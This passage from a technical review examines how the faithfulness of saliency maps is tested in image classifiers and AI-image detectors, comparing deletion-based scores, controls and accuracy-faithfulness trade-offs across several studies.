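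Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it fully removes a patch without inserting unusual intensities, and they note that it separates the methods better. But wider separation from a random order doesn't prove that the test is better. Following a smooth map removes solid areas, which may do more damage than removing scattered patches regardless of what the map highlights, as Song and colleagues found with ROAR. Comparing the maps with a smooth order that ignores the model would show how much of the separation comes from the shape of the removed areas.

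The ranking also depended on which part of the curve was scored. Over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout had the better deletion score (0.110 against 0.117 for Grad-CAM), while Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). The paper gives two different deletion scores for GMAR-L1 under attention masking, 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the two leading methods.

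Another pitfall is comparing class-specific maps with maps that aren't class-specific. Grad-CAM can explain the "malignant" output specifically, but a raw attention map is the same for all three classes. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random order's 0.512, and Gradient Attention Rollout's worsened from 0.336 to 0.409. Plain last-layer attention scored 0.407. Much of the leading methods' advantage therefore came from explaining a specific class.

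Anyone running a test must also choose which class's probability to record. Poolpol and colleagues list the choice between the predicted and the true class among the decisions that can affect results, but they don't report a comparison. The choice matters only when the classifier is wrong, which at an accuracy of 0.57 is 43% of scans.

Suppose a scan is malignant, but the network gives "benign" a probability of 0.6 and "malignant" 0.2. A deletion curve for the predicted class starts at 0.6 and should fall as the evidence disappears. A deletion curve for the true class starts at 0.2 and may rise when the evidence for "benign" is removed. The area under it is likely to be small whatever the map shows, which counts as a good deletion score. The insertion curve for the true class ends at 0.2, so the area under it is also likely to be small, but a small area is a bad score for insertion.

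Scoring the true class therefore makes the measurement depend on the model's competence. Maps for groups of images that the model often misclassifies will tend to look more faithful on deletion and less faithful on insertion, even if the maps are equally good for every group. Scoring the predicted class avoids this, although the starting probability still varies with the model's confidence.

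## The same maps tested on two detectors of AI-generated photographs

The correlation of +0.94 between competence and faithfulness in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* comes from comparing images from different generators. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov et al., 2026) compared two detectors instead. On locally edited photographs, no map did better than a random one on the weak detector, while 12 of 17 did on the better detector. This seems to support a link between faithfulness and competence, but the scores on the weak detector are too imprecise to rule out other explanations.

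### Photographs from marketplace reviews

Online marketplaces approve some refunds based on photographs attached to customer reviews, so a customer can profit from a forged picture of a damaged product. Kuturin and colleagues collected 186,527 images: 169,751 real review photographs and 16,776 images from ten generators. They put all images of a given product in either the training set or the test set, so that a detector couldn't score well by memorizing products.

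The two detectors have the same design. A large pretrained transformer with fixed weights summarises the image, and a small trained network combines this summary with 44 hand-designed pixel measurements to produce a logit for "synthetic". The team compressed the training images differently for each detector.

The main measure of competence is PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision (the share of flagged images that are synthetic) against recall (the share of synthetic images that the detector flags). A random ranking scores about 0.09 here, the share of synthetic images in the test set, compared with 0.5 on ROC-AUC.

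### A near-perfect score from file compression

The team's strongest early model had a PR-AUC of 0.9999 on the test images. But the real photographs were all WebP files, because their hosting service had converted them, and the synthetic images were all JPEG files. When the team converted the synthetic test images to WebP too, the model's PR-AUC fell to 0.7254. Most of its apparent competence had come from telling the two file formats apart. Separating the products had not prevented this, because the formats differed in the same way in the training and test data.

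The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 on the converted files, which suggests that the conversion doesn't destroy the evidence of synthesis. But this is a weak check, since none of the five scored above 0.30 on the original files.

The team first tried to fix the problem by converting the synthetic training images to WebP and retraining. The new model reached 0.9976 on test images prepared in the same way. But on synthetic files in their original JPEG form, it detected only 24.7%, and its median probability that a file was synthetic was 0.0004. It had learned to recognise the team's converter. In a small check by hand, it labelled every file that had passed through the converter as fake, including real photographs. This model is the weak detector in the comparison of maps.

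For the better detector, the team put real and synthetic images through the same final conversion. Its PR-AUC on the original files averaged 0.892 over three training runs, compared with 0.680 for the same design with the first repair. Compression still affects its scores. When the team scored 3,000 test files under eight compression histories, 33% crossed the decision threshold under at least one history.

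The format shortcut also changed which generators looked easy. Two models trained on the files as collected had a PR-AUC of about 0.95 on both riverflow and mai_image, two of the ten generators. The better detector also scored 0.954 on riverflow, but only 0.366 on mai_image. The competence values in any correlation with faithfulness across these generators would therefore depend on whether the detector could use the file format. The maps wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because a map can be faithful to a compression cue.

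### The test a map has to pass

Kuturin and colleagues accept a map only if removing what it highlights moves the detector's logit more than removing what a trivial control highlights. They used three controls: random noise, a centred blob and an edge map of the image. The test has four steps:

1. Blur regions of the image in the order in which the map ranks them, and compute the AOPC from the changes in the logit.
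2. Do the same with the control, and subtract its AOPC from the map's.
3. Average the differences over all the images.
4. Resample the images 2,000 times to get a 95% interval for the average. The map passes if the whole interval is above zero.

Using the logit avoids saturation in the probability. The team also normalised each image's scores using its logits from before any removal and after complete blurring.

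The rule requires a comparison with the best trivial control, but for faithfulness the team always used the random map. On edited photographs, the centred blob scored slightly higher on average than the random map (by 0.037, with an interval that includes zero). The two weakest maps that passed beat the random map by 0.045 and 0.051, so they might not have beaten the blob.

The better detector's test used 200 photographs in which an editing tool had inserted an object or repainted a region, and 60 fully generated images. The weak detector's test used 100 edited photographs and 60 fully generated images. The table shows some of the maps' advantages over the random map, with their intervals.

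| Map | Weak detector, edited | Better detector, edited | Better detector, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | −0.06 (−0.47 to 0.32) | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | −0.18 (−0.57 to 0.23) | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | 0.24 (−0.04 to 0.56) | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.06 (−0.27 to 0.13) | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
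| Grad-CAM | −0.17 (−0.59 to 0.13) | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Centred blob | 0.03 (−0.50 to 0.55) | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |

(Attention rollout multiplies a transformer's attention weights across its layers.)

On the better detector, 12 of the 17 maps passed on edited photographs and 8 passed on generated images. The 17 include the blob and the edge map, which are not attribution methods and did not pass, so 12 of the 15 attribution methods did better than random on the edited photographs. On the weak detector, none passed on edited photographs and 2 of 13 passed on generated images. Kuturin and colleagues regard two passes in 26 tests as about what chance would produce.

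### Does the contrast come from competence?

The weak detector classified 96 of the 100 edited photographs as real. Kuturin and colleagues therefore describe its maps as explanations of a nearly constant negative output, and conclude that the ranking of attribution methods depends on the detector as well as the methods.

But the failure to find an advantage on the weak detector doesn't show that the maps were less faithful there. On edited photographs, the weak detector's intervals in the table are about 6 to 13 times as wide as the better detector's, and the smaller number of photographs would account for a factor of only about 1.4. Attention rollout had a higher average on the weak detector (0.24 against 0.159), but it showed no advantage there because its interval reached below zero. For every map tested on both detectors, the better detector's average on edited photographs lies inside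 the weak detector's interval, so the data are compatible with no difference in faithfulness.

The normalisation may be part of the reason. If blurring the whole image hardly changes the logit, dividing by that change magnifies small fluctuations, just as dividing by a starting margin near zero does.

Results within the better detector don't fit a simple link with competence either. The team built it to recognise fully generated images, and it detected only 142 of the 368 edited photographs in the full collection. Yet 10 of the 12 maps that passed on edited photographs had a smaller advantage on generated images, the opposite of what we would expect if competence were the main influence. This is probably because an edit concentrates much of the evidence in one place, while a fully generated image has traces throughout, so removing one region affects the detector about as much as removing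 another.

The detector caught 75 of the 200 edited photographs and missed the other 125. The study gives one faithfulness average for all 200, so it doesn't show whether the maps were more faithful on the photographs the detector caught.

### No advantage for Grad-CAM

The three methods that failed on the edited photographs are all related to Grad-CAM, and none had a demonstrable advantage on the generated images. Grad-CAM itself did worse than random on those images.

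Grad-CAM is nevertheless a common choice for explaining deepfake detectors. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2024) describes Grad-CAM's use with an ensemble of detectors, and notes that most research on explainable deepfake detection relies on judging heat maps by eye on a few examples. Both a map centred on a face and a centred blob are likely to look convincing in such a check.

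The marketplace result may not apply to all these detectors. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. Using it on a transformer requires rearranging the patches into a grid and choosing a layer, and both steps can change the map considerably. Grad-CAM did well on ImageNet in the older deletion tests that Hesse and colleagues ran, so its failure here might come from the transformer, the task, or both. Traces of synthesis are often fine textures spread over the whole picture, so a coarse map suited to finding a compact object may miss them.

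### Blur, mean colour and negative maps

All the advantages above depend on using blur as the replacement. Occlusion maps in this study also come from blurring one region at a time, so the test favours occlusion and related methods, as Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge.

They also tried the mean colour as a second replacement, but only on the weak detector. It reversed the sign of the scores for a family of methods that work on superpixels, which are small connected areas of similar pixels. The method that blurs one superpixel at a time went from −0.755 to +2.359. The centred blob, which contains no information about the detector, also went from −0.761 to +1.412, so the reversal isn't evidence that the maps became informative.

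When the mean colour is used, none of the averages is reliably different from zero. The interval around +2.359 runs from −0.15 to 6.56, and a few photographs dominate the average. The superpixel method beat the random map on only 53 of 120 photographs. The reversal is a good reason to distrust these scores on the weak detector, but it doesn't show what would happen on the better one.

RISE had the highest average on edited photographs, but only 5 of its 200 maps contained any positive relevance. RISE weights random masks by the detector's output, so if the logit stays negative under every mask, the whole map is negative. Such a map still ranks the regions, and AOPC uses only this ranking, so the team could test all 200 maps. But software that displays only positive evidence would show a blank picture for 195 of them.

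On the weak detector, the 96 photographs without positive relevance were exactly the 96 that it classified as real. The better detector classified 75 photographs as AI-generated, but only 5 maps had positive relevance, perhaps because masking large parts of a picture often turned a positive logit negative.

### Finding the edit is a different task

The team knew which region each editing tool had been asked to change, so they could also measure whether the maps highlighted it. Pixel AP ranks the pixels by their map values and measures how highly the edited ones rank. The pointing score is the share of maps whose highest value falls inside the edited region.

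| Map | Faithfulness advantage | Pixel AP | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.466 | 0.440 |
| Pooling decomposition | 0.045 | 0.138 | 0.240 |
| Centred blob | 0.037 (not reliable) | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edge map | 0.015 (not reliable) | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| Random map | 0 | 0.170 | 0.075 |

The region ensemble, which combines three of the team's own methods, and the centred blob have almost the same pixel AP, but only the ensemble passed the faithfulness test. Pooling decomposition, which divides the logit among the transformer's patches, passed the test on both kinds of image. Its pixel AP was lower than random noise's, but its pointing score was higher. The edge map had the best pointing score of any map the team could score on all 200 photographs.

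Large edits usually cover the middle of the picture, which raises the blob's score. The ensemble had the higher pixel AP on small edits (0.336 against 0.290), but the blob scored much higher on the largest ones (0.925 against 0.743).

The reference regions are also imprecise. For one editing tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region it was meant to change, so a map could lose points for marking real evidence of editing. Kuturin and colleagues offer their ensemble to moderators as a way to locate edits and say it is not an explanation. They didn't test whether it helps anyone decide a refund claim.

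### Adding faint noise instead of removing regions

Gowrisankar and Thing (2023) argue in *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models* that removal tests are poorly suited to deepfake detectors. Removing a goldfish from a photograph should lower the score for "goldfish", because the classifier has learned what goldfish look like. A deepfake detector learns patterns in the parts of a face, so a face with a blanked-out eye is hardly a fair input. According to Tsigos and colleagues, Gowrisankar and Thing found that removal could even raise detection accuracy.

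Their alternative uses pairs of a real photograph and its manipulated version:

1. Compute a map for the detector's "real" verdict on the real photograph, and find the part of the face it highlights.
2. Add noise too faint to see to the same part of the fake, searching for a pattern that makes the detector answer "real".
3. Compare the detector's accuracy on the fakes before and after. A larger fall counts in favour of the attribution method.

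The search tries random noise patterns and moves towards those that raise the "real" score, so it needs only the detector's outputs.

Tsigos and colleagues object to explaining the real photograph because users want to know why a detector flagged a fake, and because marking certain parts of a real photograph as genuine makes little sense when all of it is. Their 2024 version maps the fake itself and adds noise to its one, two or three highest-ranked segments. Of the five attribution methods they tested on four kinds of face manipulation, LIME, which hides random segments and fits a simple linear model to the detector's outputs, did best overall. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, did better than RISE on three of the four manipulations, but on the marketplace photographs RISE led and Grad-CAM++ was no better than random. The two studies used different detectors and tests, and the 2024 comparison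 included no trivial control.

The results also go against a positive link with competence:

| Manipulation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after noise in LIME's top segment |
|---|---|---|
| FaceSwap | 0.982 | 0.864 |
| DeepFakes | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Face2Face | 0.977 | 0.803 |
| NeuralTextures | 0.924 | 0.579 |

The detector was least accurate on NeuralTextures, and accuracy fell most there with all five methods. This could mean that the maps were most faithful where the detector was weakest. It could also be because less confident decisions are easier to overturn, whatever the map highlights, or because NeuralTextures alters only the mouth region, which may make the evidence easier to attack in one place. Four groups of images are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

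Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, apply the same objection to how the maps are made. LIME, RISE and similar methods normally hide regions with blur or a flat colour. Their versions instead fill each region from a copy of the fake, covered in faint noise, that the detector classifies as real. On the noise test, this change improved LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) for all four manipulations. It improved RISE for two and made it worse for the other two.

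The new maps and the test depend on the same kind of noise, so maps built to find regions sensitive to it have an advantage, much as occlusion benefits from a test based on blur. Tsigos and colleagues reply that the processes don't overlap, because one alters the whole image and the other only selected segments, but this difference doesn't remove the advantage. Also, a region where faint noise can overturn a decision may not be the region that led to the decision.

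### The size of attributions across generators

Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, compared attributions across generators for a different purpose, which was to rate how realistic each generator's images are. They trained a separate classifier for each generator on each of four image collections, 40 in all, and made maps with Integrated Gradients. Their measure of attribution size is

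s(g) = w × mean over images ( median over pixels ( Σ |attribution| ) )

where g is the generator, w is a fixed scaling factor and the sum runs over the three colour channels. They combine it with the classifier's accuracy a(g):

score(g) = a(g) + a(g)¹⁰⁰ × (1 − s(g))

Across the generators in each collection, this score correlated negatively (−0.69 to −0.96) with the human error rate, which is how often people err when telling real images from generated ones. Among classifiers that recognised little beyond their own generator's images, attributions tended to be larger for generators with higher human error rates.

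Much of the combined score comes from accuracy. The factor a(g)¹⁰⁰ is 0.37 at 99% accuracy and 0.006 at 95%, so the maps have almost no influence unless the classifier is nearly perfect.

The size of an attribution also doesn't indicate whether it is faithful. Shuffling all the pixels of a map would leave s(g) unchanged, even though the map would mark the wrong places. Ristori and colleagues ran no removal test, so their correlations don't show whether the classifiers depended on the highlighted pixels.

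Ristori and colleagues found that maps from Grad-CAM and its relatives often marked similar central areas whichever generator the classifier was trained on, which fits these methods' poor results on the marketplace photographs. Classifiers trained on one face generator caught 99.5% of its fakes but only 0.03% of those from other face generators. They infer that such a classifier detects traces of one generator and labels an image "real" by default when it finds none. A map of that default label may have no particular region to mark.

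## Evidence across training stages and across models

When the images stay the same and the network changes, differences in image texture or content can't explain a correlation between faithfulness and competence. Studies of this kind that follow one network through training get different results from those that compare separate network designs.

### One network over the course of training

In 2015 Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and computed its AOPC (the average output lost as the top-ranked regions are removed) at different points in training. AOPC and classification performance rose together. Their explanation is that a well-trained network captures the relevant structures in an image, while a poorly trained one relies on global image statistics and produces less meaningful maps.

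They suggest that the AOPC could indicate how well a network performs on unlabelled images, because each map explains whichever class the network predicts and the test therefore needs no labels. They limit this suggestion to networks of the same design and leave a thorough study of the relation to future research. The experiment covers one modest dataset.

Even if their explanation is right, the early maps may still have been faithful. If a network relies on the overall colour of a picture, no small region matters much, so removing the top-ranked regions has little effect even if the map is accurate. The paper also says that a random classifier will give random heatmaps. But a network with random weights still responds to some pixels more than others, and a map could show those pixels correctly.

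Growing confidence could also produce the rise. Suppose the predicted class leads each of the other nine classes by the same margin, and three regions contribute half, a third and a sixth of that margin. During training, the margin grows from 1 to 3 to 6 logits, but each region's share stays the same and the map ranks the regions correctly throughout.

| Stage | Lead in logits | Starting probability | AOPC, correct order | AOPC, reverse order |
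|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Late | 6 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The AOPC rises sixfold even though the map is perfect at every stage and the predicted label never changes. Neither subtracting a bad map's score nor measuring the lead itself would remove this rise.

The example shows that confidence alone can produce a large rise, but it doesn't show that confidence produced all of the rise on CIFAR-10. Samek and colleagues don't describe any correction for confidence, so both explanations remain possible. Like AOPC, the network's average confidence can be computed without labels, and it takes much less computation than a deletion curve. To be useful as a sign of performance, AOPC would have to predict accuracy better than confidence does, and the paper doesn't include that comparison.

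### Ninety snapshots of three networks

The closest replication is by Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*. They trained three convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer design that borrows features from transformers) from scratch on each of three 80-class subsets of ImageNet. They took ten snapshots from each of the nine training runs, 90 in all, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

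Faithfulness correlation, which compares attributions with the effects of removing groups of features, showed no consistent trend with accuracy on any of the three networks. The result was the same for Grad-CAM and for CRAFT, which finds recurring visual concepts in a network's internal activity and estimates how much each one contributes to a prediction.

Two other scores for CRAFT are based on removing the most important concepts, one with retraining and one without. Both rose with accuracy on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny but stayed fairly low on VGG-16. So whether CRAFT explanations appear to improve during training depends on the kind of score used.

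The scores that rose are the ones that can grow with the network's output. With 80 classes, chance is 1.25%, so a network with 10% accuracy can lose at most about 9 percentage points before it reaches chance, while one with 80% can lose nearly 79. A retraining score that doesn't correct for this will tend to favour later snapshots. The faithfulness correlation doesn't grow in this way. This pattern fits the suspicion about the 2015 result, but VGG-16 fits it less well, because its removal scores barely moved even though its accuracy also rose.

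Some of the paper's summary statements do not match its detailed results. The summary lists better correctness (a test of whether explanations change when the weights are randomised) and lower sensitivity to small changes in the image among the benefits of training the two more complex networks. In the results, CRAFT's correctness worsens as accuracy rises on both networks, and explanations generally become more sensitive.

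Grad-CAM maps also became more concentrated as VGG-16 and, to a lesser degree, ResNet-50 grew more accurate. Compact heat maps look more convincing, so someone watching them during training could easily believe they were becoming more faithful. Göller and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Terzieva and colleagues in which attributions kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. Maps from an accurate snapshot of a network may therefore still be unsettled, but they could be faithful if the network itself is still changing.

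*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tests faithfulness without removal by planting a known feature, such as a watermark, in the training images, so that the network can reach high accuracy only by using it. As accuracy rises during training, the network must be relying more on the planted feature, and a faithful map should give that feature a growing share of the attribution. SHAP did this fairly consistently with watermarks. For the other saliency maps and planted features, the trend was very mild or noisy. In those cases, the mismatch between the map and the network may well have grown as the network improved.

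### The trade-off across ImageNet networks

In 2024, Hesse and colleagues compared fully trained networks using IDSDS, their single-deletion score that a change in calibration can't raise. They changed one design choice at a time in ResNet-50 and also tested other architectures.

Two of the changes removed parts of the network: batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable, and bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. The accuracies below are from the versions fine-tuned for the test. The third column is the accuracy lost when each image is missing the patch whose removal does the most damage.

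| Network | Accuracy | Points lost without the worst-case patch | IDSDS compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.92% | 23.0 | – |
| ResNet-18 (fewer layers) | 70.55% | 27.1 | higher |
| ResNet-152 (more layers) | 78.78% | 21.3 | lower |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.47% | 20.8 | lower for almost all methods |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.14% | 25.8 | higher |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or bias | 73.28% | 25.2 | higher still for almost all methods |
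| VGG-16 | 72.07% | 25.8 | higher |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 82.74% | 18.2 | lower |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.81% | 37.6 | higher |
| BagNet-33 | 68.37% | 13.2 | much higher |

Every network in the table that is more accurate than ResNet-50 has a lower IDSDS, and every less accurate one has a higher IDSDS. Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's best score against its accuracy and describe the two as anticorrelated. They call this the first large-scale empirical confirmation of the often-mentioned trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Their tests of depth, batch normalisation and bias gave the same results when repeated on VGG networks.

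The paper gives exact scores only for ResNet-50 and the two self-explaining networks and plots the rest, so the sizes of most of these effects are hard to state. The B-cos network scores 0.06 higher on IDSDS than the best method on ResNet-50 but is 1.1 points less accurate, while BagNet-33 scores 0.54 higher and is 8.6 points less accurate. Adding depth lowers IDSDS more per point of accuracy gained than adding width does.

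So how much the score falls as accuracy rises depends on the network's design, and accuracy itself may not cause the fall. Removing batch normalisation changes how a network computes its answer, and the small loss of accuracy could be a side effect. Also, eight of the eleven networks for which the paper lists accuracies are ResNets or variants of them, so the eleven provide less evidence than unrelated designs would.

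The third column of the table shows that, apart from BagNet-33, networks with a lower IDSDS than ResNet-50 lose less accuracy when the worst-case patch is missing, and those with a higher IDSDS lose more. Accurate networks may find the same evidence in several places, in which case single deletion gives a correct map a poor score, as with the car's two wheels. Or they may simply have larger margins and so keep the right label more often. Either way, a lower IDSDS can mean that the maps are worse or that the test suits the network less well.

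BagNet-33 is an exception that fits this reading. It loses the least accuracy of all, but single deletion suits its window-by-window design almost perfectly.

The best attribution method also varied by network. Methods related to Grad-CAM tended to do best on high-scoring networks, while a version of Integrated Gradients did best on low-scoring ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that looking at the last layer may be enough for a simple network but not a complicated one. A study that used only Grad-CAM could therefore find a steeper trade-off than one that chose the best method for each network.

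### Wafer maps and the choice of method

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) also found better scores on a less accurate network, though the result depended heavily on the test. They trained four kinds of network to sort defect maps of semiconductor wafers into nine classes, and gave each the attribution method that seemed to suit its design. The less accurate network, a small transformer with attention rollout, had an area under the deletion curve of 0.211, where lower is better. The other three, with Grad-CAM, had areas of 0.432 to 0.525.

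When Jia and colleagues used RISE on all four networks, the areas under the deletion curves shrank to about 0.1 and most of the difference disappeared. The advantage had evidently come from the explanation method, not from the network's accuracy. Replacing the removed regions with blur instead of zeros reversed the order of the networks. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score is a property of the combination of model, explanation method and perturbation. Their results also rest on deletion curves, which depend on each network's confidence, so they only weakly support a trade-off.

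### Thirty thousand small networks

In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) asked how closely attribution maps follow a network's predictions. They used an existing collection of small convolutional networks, with 30,000 for each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). All the networks have three convolutional layers and 4,970 parameters, but they differ in their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the optimiser.

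The creators of the collection drew these settings at random, which makes it reasonable to treat a setting like a drug in a medical trial and measure its effect. The method works as follows:

1. Take one test image and one setting, such as the optimiser.
2. Compare networks that differ in this setting, and measure how different their predictions for the image are.
3. Measure in the same way how different their attribution maps are.
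4. Repeat this for other settings and images, and correlate the effects on the maps with the effects on the predictions.
5. Shuffle the predictions among the networks, recompute each map so that it explains the prediction its network was dealt, and correlate again.

The difference between two predictions or two maps, a and b, is

d(a, b) = 2 − 2 exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

where ‖a − b‖ is the ordinary distance between the two lists of numbers and γ sets the scale. The value is 0 if a and b are identical and approaches 2 as they move apart. Other measures of difference gave similar patterns.

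Shuffling breaks the link between a network's settings and the prediction that its map explains, so any correlation that remains must come from the settings affecting the map in some other way. Subtracting the remaining correlation from the original gives a rough estimate of how much of the settings' influence passes through the prediction. As a reference, Karimi and colleagues invented an "identity" explanation that copies the prediction, so its original correlation is always 1.

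They compared networks only with others of similar accuracy, in eight groups. These are the accuracy ranges, in per cent, for four of the groups:

| Group | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | 5–15 | 7–17 | 4–11 | 1–11 |
| 40th to 60th percentile | 25–33 | 19.5–19.6 | 35–73 | 47–68 |
| 80th to 90th percentile | 38–46 | 33–51 | 89–95 | 76–82 |
| Top 1% | 50–57 | 65–78 | 97–98 | 85–88 |

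On CIFAR-10, the "top-performing" networks are wrong almost half the time, and the lowest group's accuracy is close to chance. The SVHN networks with 19.5% to 19.6% accuracy probably predict the most common digit for every image.

For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the correlation between effects on maps and effects on predictions was higher in the more accurate groups but fell in the top 1%. It peaked at about 0.5, well below the reference value of 1. For Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), little of the settings' influence on the maps passed through the prediction in any group.

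The main finding is that the part of the influence that passes through the prediction was smaller for every method than for the identity explanation, and that this shortfall grew as the networks became more accurate. Karimi and colleagues conclude that in better networks more of the explanation comes from something other than the prediction, which worries them because people are more likely to deploy those networks. The rising correlation for the two gradient methods doesn't contradict this, because the correlation and the shortfall are different quantities.

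The correlation may fall in the top group partly for statistical reasons. Accurate networks mostly agree with each other, so the predictions in that group vary little, and a correlation usually shrinks when one of its variables has a narrow range. The paper reports the narrower range of predictions but does not estimate how much it lowers the correlation.

### Why following the prediction is not faithfulness

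Suppose two networks label a picture "wolf" with the same probability, one because of the snow and the other because of the animal's ears. Faithful maps for the two networks must differ even though the predictions are identical. In the treatment-effect analysis, this difference counts against the maps, because a setting has changed the explanation without changing the prediction.

The analysis counts the settings' effects on the network's weights as part of the direct influence when those effects don't show in the network's output. An appendix to the paper shows this by adding the weights to the causal diagram as a separate item. But the weights determine which pixels the network uses, so a faithful map has to respond to them. Accurate networks can reach the same answer in different ways, in which case perfectly faithful maps could show the same growing shortfall.

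The identity explanation has the opposite defect, because it follows the prediction perfectly but contains no information about which part of the image mattered. Karimi and colleagues accept that it is useless as an explanation and warn against relying on their measure alone.

The result is still evidence against some maps. If two networks respond to the same pixels and give the same answers, a map that changes between them is wrong, and such changes could explain Grad-CAM's weak link to the prediction. However, the analysis can't separate these errors from legitimate differences between networks. It also sets all negative attributions to zero, which discards the sign, and the sign mattered a lot under single deletion. The finding is therefore a reason to check maps on accurate networks, but it doesn't measure a fall in faithfulness.

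### Networks trained to withstand noise

Methods that make a network robust often change its accuracy too, so a comparison of robust and ordinary networks can mix up the two. The 2023 EvalAttAI study by Nielsen and colleagues partly separates them. It compares an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which works with probability distributions over its weights instead of fixed values. Their validation accuracies were:

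| Dataset | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 70% | 68% |
| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 85% | 86% | 76% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 92% | 93% | 84% |

The ordinary and noise-trained networks are almost equally accurate on the three medical datasets, so a difference between their maps there would suggest an effect of robustness rather than accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies differ by 14 percentage points.

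Nielsen and colleagues found that deletion and insertion gave nearly opposite rankings of the attribution methods, so they developed a test that removes nothing. It adds a faint copy of the map a to the image x, over and over:

x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1 × a

The network's accuracy is measured after each step s, relative to its accuracy when the map is random noise. The faster this relative accuracy falls, the more faithful the map is considered to be.

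No network did consistently better than the others across the six attribution methods and four datasets. Robust networks had better scores with some methods and worse with others. The Bayesian network did best with plain gradients, the method the paper recommends, although it had the lowest accuracy on every dataset. On these data, high accuracy was not necessary for a good score. But the Bayesian network differs from the others in more than accuracy, so the result doesn't establish a negative relation between accuracy and score.

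The test also favours plain gradients because it uses small changes. A network that withstands noise may also withstand the added map, which would make its maps look less faithful. Dividing by the result for random noise only partly corrects for this, because a network can resist random noise and a patterned change to different degrees.

Results from *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also suggest that saliency maps can become tidier without becoming more faithful. The paper combines adversarial training, which teaches a network to give consistent answers for slightly altered images, with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps. The resulting saliency maps were sparser and more stable, but the paper claims only that the training did not reduce faithfulness, as measured by ROAD.

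### Which comparison gives which sign

| What varies | Study | Score | As accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Samek and colleagues | AOPC | rises |
| Training stage | Göller and colleagues | faithfulness correlation | no consistent trend |
| Training stage | Göller and colleagues | removal of concepts (CRAFT) | rises on two of three networks |
| Network design | Hesse and colleagues | IDSDS | falls |
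| Training settings | Karimi and colleagues | influence passing through the prediction | falls further behind the reference |
| Training method | Nielsen and colleagues | accuracy after adding the map | no consistent trend |

The clear increases in measured faithfulness come from following a network through training, with scores that can grow because the network has more confidence or accuracy to lose, while the clear decrease comes from comparing different designs with a rank-based score. Because both the comparison and the score changed, it is unclear which one reversed the trend. The faithfulness correlations suggest that the score matters a great deal, because the upward trend for CRAFT disappeared when only the score changed.

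A simple experiment is still missing, which is to compute the IDSDS for saved snapshots of a single network after briefly fine-tuning each one on images with missing patches. If the score rose over training, that would support the 2015 explanation without relying on growing confidence. If it fell, that would suggest that the trade-off isn't only due to network design. None of these studies directly addresses the +0.94 across generators, where the images vary, so the relation could be negative between networks and positive between groups of images.

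## Evidence across classes, subgroups, and right and wrong predictions

Comparisons within one network avoid the design differences that complicate comparisons between networks. But the images still differ, and so does the class that each map explains. If a network is mostly right on one group of images and mostly wrong on another, its maps for the two groups will often explain different classes, and this alone can change a faithfulness score.

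### Which class to explain when the prediction is wrong

When a prediction is wrong, a researcher has to choose between explaining the predicted class and the true one. Suppose a network with many classes labels a husky "wolf", and removing each of three patches lowers the logits as follows:

| Patch | Drop in "wolf" logit | Drop in "dog" logit | Drop in the lead of "wolf" over "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
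| Snow | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ears | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Collar | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A faithful map for "wolf" ranks the snow first and explains the answer the network gave. A faithful map for "dog" ranks the collar first, because the network detected that evidence for the right answer even though other evidence outweighed it. Finding the cause of the mistake requires the "wolf" map or a map of the lead in the last column. The "dog" map shows whether the network noticed the collar.

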